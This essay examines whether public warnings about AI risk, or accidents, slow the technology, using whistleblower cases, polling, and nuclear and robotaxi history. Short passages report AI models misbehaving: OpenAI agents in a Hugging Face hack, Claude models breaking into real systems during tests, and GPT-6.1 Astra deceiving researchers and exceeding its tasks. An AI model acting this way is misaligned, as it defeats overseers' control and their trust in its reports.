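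Since then lawmakers have offered some protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, shields employees from retaliation if their jobs involve assessing risk, managing safety or responding to incidents, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025). San Francisco Public Press found that earlier drafts also covered other employees, contractors and board members, but lawmakers dropped those groups in the last weeks before the vote. Sunny Gandhi, whose organisation Encode AI co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise by saying that companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets.

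An employee who reports a dangerous but lawful practice before it hurts anyone must now show that it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law also doesn't stop a company from taking back an employee's shares, as OpenAI had threatened to do. New York sets a lower bar by relying on an existing law that covers employees who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

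A federal bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025 would apply a similar standard nationwide, and Congress was still considering it in August 2026. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, note that the bill might not cover the outside evaluators whom labs hire to test their models. Sayidali and colleagues add that it helps people only after they have spoken. They cite a finding by Congress's audit office that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage people from speaking even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. American financial regulators deal with this by punishing companies for merely imposing such agreements.

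Anthropic's staff may have gained another protection when the company sold shares to the public in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that a federal law protects employees of listed companies from retaliation if they report that shareholders are being defrauded. The law covers an employee who thinks a company has lied to investors about a danger, but not one who thinks it has described the danger accurately and is going ahead anyway.

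### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

OpenAI says the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), it didn't disclose the specific reasons.

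Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak said elsewhere that a manager told him orally that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and the three add in the letter that OpenAI was writing its rules for the investigation as it went along. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. He says that senior people supported this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

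Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which she had access to for recruiting. She says she later asked the IT department to remove that access, but it didn't. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's newest models to the press.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers' account is detailed, but nobody independent has checked it. OpenAI's is vague, though employers often have legal reasons for not publishing their findings about former staff. The two sides may agree on some of the facts, since Wang accepts that she opened the email. OpenAI had also fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 over alleged leaks, and The Decoder reported then that nobody outside the company knew what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner said he was really fired for sending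 the board a memo about poor security, but thezvi noted in *OpenAI #8* that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

Korbak and his co-authors say that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, but the fear would be understandable even if all three had broken the rules. Someone who sees a colleague escorted out and never learns which rule the colleague broke will probably call the outside auditor less often.

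### The year staff spoke up

Despite these pressures, many more lab employees spoke publicly in 2026 than before. The safest way to do so was to sign the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei signed it, as did Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and the chief scientist of Meta AI, so junior employees could sign without defying their bosses. According to the letter from Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. The statement doesn't mention extinction, but some signatories were much blunter in the personal comments underneath. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

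John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Employees may each be worried but assume their colleagues aren't, so nobody wants to speak first. A public list of 1,171 names lets them all see at once that others share their concern.

Jacob Coxon took a bigger risk on 8 September, when he resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He told Wired that the Hugging Face hack had helped spur his decision, according to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. In posts quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing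 in the press to sound sensible" while admitting to fear in private.

Nobody can check private conversations, but some colleagues backed Coxon up. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Altman's public statements also offer one example of the softening Coxon described. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and economic effects, but not extinction. He may have changed his mind in between.

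Coxon's argument wasn't new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same, and concludes that the difference was the message's reach and the politics of the moment. Ian Krietzberg, a reporter quoted by Fortune (2026), objected that Coxon wasn't really a whistleblower, since he revealed no secret practices. This is accurate, so whistleblower law had little to offer Coxon. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) asked the colleagues who rushed to agree with Coxon why they hadn't spoken sooner. Schulman's point about common knowledge suggests part of the answer, although anyone at the labs who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to post.

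Later that month the non-profit Palisade Research released video testimonies from current and former lab researchers on frominside.ai. Reuters described them in a report that The Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Several speakers said their fears were sincere and that labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that he and his field had a duty "to be direct". Palisade was looking for worried people, so the videos show how such people feel about their employers but not how common they are.

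In November, less than two months after the OpenAI dismissals, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI were still willing to talk to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". Mills's sources were anonymous, so readers can't judge how well placed each of them was.

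### Whether fear is a sales pitch

Many critics think these warnings are good for business. A company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, which may attract investors. The warnings may also invite regulation that only established companies can afford. All of this could be true even if the people giving the warnings are sincere. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that it now seems to believe it. He is dismayed that journalists so rarely asked why the people who build AI should know best what it will do to the world.

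Lab culture could have a similar effect. Anthropic's founders started the company largely out of concern about safety, so a worried applicant may fit in there better than a relaxed one. Marks observes that senior people worry more, which may be because experience teaches them to or because Anthropic hires and promotes people who worry. The frominside.ai speakers found the opposite incentive at their labs, where model builders got the applause. Both accounts could be true, because a lab can admire people who talk about danger and still reward people who ship products.

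Lovely tested the sales theory in December 2024 by looking up what technology executives had said. If fear were good for the industry, the heads of its richest companies should have been spreading it. Musk was the only current leader of a very large technology company who explicitly called AI an existential risk. Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Amazon's Jeff Bezos had called the idea "overhyped". Huang had compared AI to a microwave oven, yet Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years.

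Nvidia is not the fairest test of the theory, though, because Huang sells chips to everyone and doesn't need customers to believe that any one model is frighteningly clever. A young company with no revenue has a better reason to sound alarming, since it needs donors and recruits. So the theory has to be about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders did warn of extinction, and it matters when they gave those warnings.

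Altman published his remark about the greatest threat to humanity in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI existed. Amodei co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, years before he founded Anthropic, though a paper on safety isn't necessarily a warning of extinction. His co-author Paul Christiano supported Coxon's warning in 2026, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Soares and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were warning about smarter-than-human AI before either company existed, and they say they told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI would probably increase the danger.

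The dates alone don't make clear why Altman's warnings softened. By June 2015, while he was helping to found OpenAI, he was saying that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In late 2023, when OpenAI had a successful product, he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. One of Lovely's readers objected that someone who used fear to win support for OpenAI, then dropped it when talking about safety no longer helped, would behave exactly this way. Lovely largely agreed that this could have happened, though he guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015. Altman may also have been sincere throughout but under growing pressure from investors and lawyers.

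The warnings of 2026 came when the companies had far more to sell. Anthropic planned to caution investors in its share offering that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That could be a boast, but companies also list risks in such documents so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding them. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, wrote that he would burn his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he would still do so once those shares were worth a fortune, which is a fair question because nobody can actually offer him that trade. Coxon did give up his shares. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of them vested.

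The companies' record on regulation gives mixed support to the accusation that they spread fear to bring about rules that suit them. If they did, they should have welcomed laws about catastrophe, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, California's first serious attempt at such a law, in 2024. OpenAI later lobbied to bring New York's stricter bill into line with California's SB 53. Anthropic supported SB 53 after giving technical advice on it, which fits the accusation somewhat better, although a company that sincerely wanted safety rules would have done the same.

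Marketing may well explain when some executives warn about AI and how they phrase their warnings. It is a poor explanation for the warnings of Kokotajlo and Coxon, who gave up or risked money to speak, or for those of Bengio, a university professor.

### Why motives don't settle the question

If Anyone Builds It, the website for the book Soares co-wrote, argues that whether talk of danger is profitable has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Soares has a book to sell, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Motives do affect how much a listener should learn from what someone says. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is gravely dangerous, and an expert would have an 80% chance of warning about the danger if it were real and a 40% chance if it weren't. Hearing the warning doubles the odds from 1:19 to 2:19, raising the reader's estimate to about 9.5%.

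Now suppose the reader finds out that the expert's company profits from fear, so the expert would have given the warning with 80% probability whether or not the danger was real. The warning then contains no information, and the estimate should go back to 5%, not to zero. Likewise, if a contract would have kept a frightened employee quiet, the employee's silence is no evidence that the product is safe.

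Sincere people can also disagree about the same events. According to Hall, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The company first treated these cases mainly as operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits saw the incidents so far as generally a computer security problem, for which better practices are achievable, though he didn't claim to know what would come next.

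Deciding between these readings takes evidence that people outside the companies can examine, because knowing who profits from each reading cannot settle the question. Axios called the warnings of September 2026 "impossible to validate or appraise". METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face hack gave outsiders much more evidence to examine. METR could write it because OpenAI had let its staff, including Korbak, talk to the auditors.

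## Whether warnings or accidents hold a technology back

If the complaint that warnings put useful AI at risk is right, a technology should slow down once people start warning about it, even if nothing has gone wrong. Russell expects accidents to do the damage instead, in which case warnings would help if they prevented accidents. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which have both faced warnings and restrictions, are test cases for these predictions, and AI now has some history to examine too.

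### Nuclear power

Russell says three accidents severely curtailed the growth of nuclear power: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Italy gave up nuclear power in 1990, and Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland later announced plans to do the same. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl.

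Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, provide the best statistical evidence for this claim. They studied the 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear plant, 15 of which were democracies in 1985. Before Chernobyl, the average democracy was adding about one reactor a year. Afterwards it added fewer than one every two years, and eventually almost none, while the decline in the other countries was much smaller. They also found that campaign money from fossil-fuel companies was associated with votes against nuclear power in Congress only after the accident. Chernobyl seems to have given the industry's competitors an opportunity to work against it politically.

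However, nuclear plants take many years to build, so the number of reactors that started up in 1987 depended mostly on what utilities ordered in the 1970s. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, report that American utilities placed their last order in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40% of all American cancellations came before the accident. The American count levelled off after Chernobyl largely because utilities had run out of old orders to finish. Chernobyl may have discouraged new orders, but utilities had placed none since 1978.

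Koomey and Hultman mainly blame economics. Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil shock, then by about 3%. Utilities like to have 15–20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but by 1975 they had 35% more, so they had little reason to build. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which is ruinous for a project that costs billions before it sells any power. Some builders had also started work with as little as a tenth of the design finished. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had not had an accident like Three Mile Island. Koomey and Hultman accept that the accident delayed some plants already under construction and made them more expensive, but they think the other causes together mattered more.

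This looks bad for Russell, but the people who gave warnings may still have helped to raise the costs. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that political and regulatory scrutiny of American nuclear power rose sharply around 1970, nine years before Three Mile Island. Plants also waited longer for an operating licence where state governments intervened more. An increase of one standard deviation in state participation went with a 9% longer wait. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics, but coal plants didn't. If building were more expensive in general in those states, coal plants should have cost more too.

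These are correlations, but they are the best evidence from nuclear power that opposition can hold a technology back before a disaster happens. The delays may also have made reactors safer. Reactors that waited longer for a licence later had fewer minor safety incidents, although nobody has shown that the wait caused this.

So Russell is right about Italy, where voters turned against nuclear power in a referendum the year after Chernobyl, but probably wrong about the United States. This history also partly supports Atkinson and Etzioni, because the benefits lost may have been enormous. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the world lost 318 million years of life to the slowdown after Chernobyl, because countries kept burning fuels that pollute the air. They warn against taking the figure literally, and they couldn't subtract the harm from meltdowns that a smaller industry avoided. The 141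 million years they attribute to the American slowdown are especially doubtful, because orders for new American reactors had stopped years before Chernobyl. But even a tenth of the total would be a terrible loss to excessive fear.

### Genetically modified crops

European governments restricted genetically modified crops though there had been no accident like Chernobyl. American farmers began planting the crops widely in 1996. From October 1998 to May 2004 the European Union approved no new modified crops, because several governments were determined to block them. A 2015 law let each member country ban growing them, and 17 countries and parts of two others did so. European farmers grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. In the United States, modified varieties cover more than 90% of the land planted with maize, soya and cotton.

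No one has shown that eating an approved genetically modified crop made anybody ill. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects it had funded and concluded that these crops were no riskier in themselves than conventionally bred ones. The most famous mishap happened in the United States in 2000, when a modified maize that regulators had approved only as animal feed turned up in taco shells and companies recalled hundreds of products. American farmers still went on to plant far more modified maize than before, while Europe gave up the technology after mostly warnings rather than accidents.

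This is much better evidence for ITIF's view than nuclear power is, but the timing complicates it. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of assuring them that beef was safe. The first large shipments of modified soya reached Europe that autumn. Europeans had just lived through a food disaster caused by a different technology, and had good reason to distrust officials who said a food was safe. Warnings about modified crops might have had much less effect ten years earlier.

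Shoppers also lost nothing they would notice by avoiding the crops, because the first varieties were made to help farmers control weeds and insects. But Europe didn't refuse modified soya, which would have been expensive to do without, and it still imports millions of tonnes to feed its animals. This suggests that a warning is most likely to stop a technology when the people who refuse it lose little by doing so. A town might lose very little by turning down a data centre, one of the huge buildings full of computers on which AI runs, but someone who uses a chatbot every day would lose a good deal by giving it up.

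### Investment and use since 2014

Warnings about AI have multiplied since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and so has investment. Stanford University's AI Index put corporate investment in AI at $252.3 billion in 2024, nearly thirteen times the figure for 2014. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion. The two figures measure different things, but neither shows a decline.

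People are using AI more as well. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who use it daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, and the share who never use it in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one in four Americans was using a chatbot daily by February 2026.

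ITIF's president warned in 2016 that doomsday talk would probably erode support for research. Some grants may have suffered, but the field as a whole did not run short of money, so the fear that warnings would bring on another AI winter has so far proved wrong.

The rise in investment doesn't show that the warnings did no harm, because investment might have grown even faster without them. If it would have risen fifteenfold by 2024 instead of thirteenfold, the warnings reduced investment by nearly $40 billion in that year alone, yet a chart of the actual figures would look just as impressive. And if a few hundred hospitals put off buying software that reads scans because their patients were nervous, the delay wouldn't be noticeable in totals dominated by chips and data centres.

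Some of the investment in AI may even have come because of the warnings. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI after each had publicly called AI a threat to humanity, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely over safety. If fear of AI led people to start two of the companies that now drive its progress, then warnings sped AI up, contrary to the usual complaint that they hold it back. ChatGPT also increased both investment and alarm, so neither necessarily caused the other.

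### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars are a better test because they are narrow AI, the argument from lost benefits relies heavily on them, and the decisions that stopped them are public.

In August 2023, ten weeks after the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, California's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo expand their driverless taxi services and sell rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The decision suggests that officials could distinguish the dangers of superintelligence from those of driverless taxis.

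On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. It also said Cruise hadn't at first shown officials the footage of the car dragging her. Cruise disputed that, but took its driverless cars off the road across the country, and a year later it admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. General Motors, which owned Cruise, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

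Waymo kept running in the same city as Cruise, with the same regulators and passengers, through the same year of headlines about extinction. Only Cruise, whose car had dragged somebody and which hadn't been frank about it, lost its permits. This comparison involves just two companies, but few comparisons in this debate are so clean. It also suggests that a company hurts its technology's prospects by saying too little about what went wrong.

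On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune's report that month, several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country. It kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

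People who worry about lost benefits could fairly object to this decision. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so some people who drove themselves on the freeway that month may have been in more danger than they would have been in a Waymo. However, the company's record on city streets may be a poor guide to freeways, and a car that tries to get around the police is alarming at 65 miles an hour. If California was too cautious, it was reacting to what the cars had done, and its caution didn't depend on warnings like Bostrom's.

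Self-driving cars are an incomplete test of whether warnings hold a technology back. A lawmaker may easily tell a taxi from a superintelligence but find it much harder to tell a helpful chatbot from one, particularly now that the same company sells the chatbot and warns about its successors. Fears about jobs also affect self-driving vehicles directly. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), said he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate "24/7". He mentioned *The Terminator* but worried mainly about his job.

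### What Americans think

In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, just after the best-publicised warnings about AI in history. It would be natural to give those warnings the credit, or the blame. But other pollsters had asked about the same thing earlier in the year:

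| Pollster | When | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | – | 2% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The February figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the May figures from YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026). The surveys aren't strictly comparable. In Pew's, 16% weren't sure, and 75% of the rest thought AI was moving too quickly. Differences between the surveys could easily hide a shift of a few points, but they should not have hidden a surge of alarm in September, and there is no sign of one. Most Americans already thought AI was moving too quickly before Coxon resigned and OpenAI's agents hacked anyone.

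The split between the parties may have changed more. YouGov found in late May and early June that 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the later AP-NORC poll, about half of Republicans and about three quarters of Democrats thought so. Trump rejected a slowdown between the two polls. Differences between pollsters can produce a shift like this, but if the change is real, some Republicans took their view of AI from the president rather than from the people who build it.

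Americans' attitudes to AI also improved for two years after the warnings of 2023, before turning down again in 2026, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The share who think AI does more harm than good has risen from 31% to nearly four in ten. Gallup (2026), which conducted the poll with Bentley University, found that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier but still more than in 2023 or 2024. The improvement after the extinction statement suggests that talk of extinction was not the main thing that turned people against AI.

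The downturn was well under way by March 2026, when Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans liked AI less even though they were using it more. The share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives had risen by 11 points in a year, to 55%. Seven in ten expected it to reduce the number of jobs. A CBS News poll that month (2026) found that more people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it, and that those who expected job losses were more likely to want restrictions.

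Data centres are a separate grievance. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% would support a new one in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their electricity bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Higher electricity costs were the biggest concern for 29%, blackouts for 24% and job losses for 21%. If public opposition stops a company from building a data centre, that opposition may be mostly about electricity bills.

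Even so, people did not necessarily ignore the warnings of September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published ten days after Coxon resigned, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, roughly what Amodei was asking for.

Being worried doesn't seem to stop people from using AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found in August that half of Americans were worried about AI, as were 48% of those who used it every day. If fear were driving large numbers of people away, we would expect daily users to be much less worried than everyone else, though some people have surely given AI up out of fear. The worry shows up more clearly in people's political views. 59% said that AI should be strictly regulated, and only 25% preferred minimal rules.

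### Bills and delays

Congress hasn't yet given that majority what it wants. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, counted three major proposals to regulate the most capable models in early December 2026, and none was law. All three would let the government block a dangerous model. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Another proposal, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. A law like these could delay useful general models much longer than any warning has so far.

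AI companies have acted faster than lawmakers. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

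OpenAI cancelled the model in response to what it had done, although it hadn't hurt anybody, so the case falls somewhere between a warning and an accident. Customers lost little, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and released another successor in November. A hospital that had bought the cancelled model might have lost more.

Anthropic's delay is the clearest example of caution without an accident. At the end of November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

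Other people's warnings may not have had much to do with Amodei's change of mind. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that it had happened over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. He is also unlikely to forget the harm a delay can do, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He still rejects a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), because of AI's benefits and because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

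The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who want a much longer slowdown, used its own model of AI progress to estimate how much Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run postpones dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic hasn't stopped the rest of its research, and the delayed run can presumably use whatever the researchers learn in the meantime.

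A delay that barely postpones the dangerous abilities probably barely postpones the useful ones that come with them, although customers may wait up to six weeks longer for one model. On this estimate, people who complain that Anthropic is depriving the public of cures and people who praise it for making the world safer are arguing about an overall delay of a few days.

Stronger measures would do more but cause longer delays. Amodei has proposed a law under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that such a law, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. Both estimates are medians from a very wide range. The argument from lost benefits has some force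 here, since a drug that AI would have helped to discover might arrive months later. But companies and governments would be choosing the delay for a stated reason, rather than reacting in a panic.

### How to tell the causes apart

Warnings, incidents, job fears and electricity bills all became more prominent in 2026, and they influence each other. In August, thezvi observed in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people had grown far more alarmed as they learned what OpenAI's models had done in a hack. Coxon said the same hack helped prompt him to resign. If a voter then read Coxon's posts and wrote to Congress, national polls taken a few months apart can't show whether the warning or the incident led to the letter.

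The cloud from the Chernobyl reactor crossed Sweden, but the fallout was much heavier in some places than in others, for reasons unrelated to politics. Mehic (2023), in *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, compared municipalities with different amounts of contamination and adjusted for what people had thought of nuclear power before the accident. Voters in the badly affected areas were more likely to vote for the Green Party. National news can't explain the extra votes, because all of Sweden had heard the same news.

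Researchers could do something similar with AI, because its troubles are spread unevenly too. Only some counties have a new data centre, translators are more exposed to AI than plumbers, and robotaxis have caused problems in some cities but have yet to arrive in others. If a polling firm asked the same people the same questions every month, researchers could see whose opinions changed after a local incident, a round of layoffs or a rise in electricity prices, and by how much. The questions would have to distinguish scanners and driverless cars from frontier models, because the argument that warnings put AI's benefits at risk depends on people confusing them.

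Warnings are harder to study this way because they reach nearly everybody at once. Researchers would need an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's that randomly assigns people to read a warning, a report of a real incident, or something about jobs or electricity bills. They should ask participants not only how worried they are, but also whether they would accept an AI reading of their own scan and which laws they would support. Following participants for several months would show whether they behaved differently.

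It might not be possible to separate the effects of warnings and accidents completely. Mehic found that the people who drove the change in Sweden were those who followed local media closely, so the fallout affected people partly through what others said about it. But regulators, hospitals and companies make most of the decisions that matter, and those decisions leave records. Somebody could list every AI product that one of them has delayed, restricted or refused since 2014, note the reason given at the time, and count how often it included a danger that had not yet happened.
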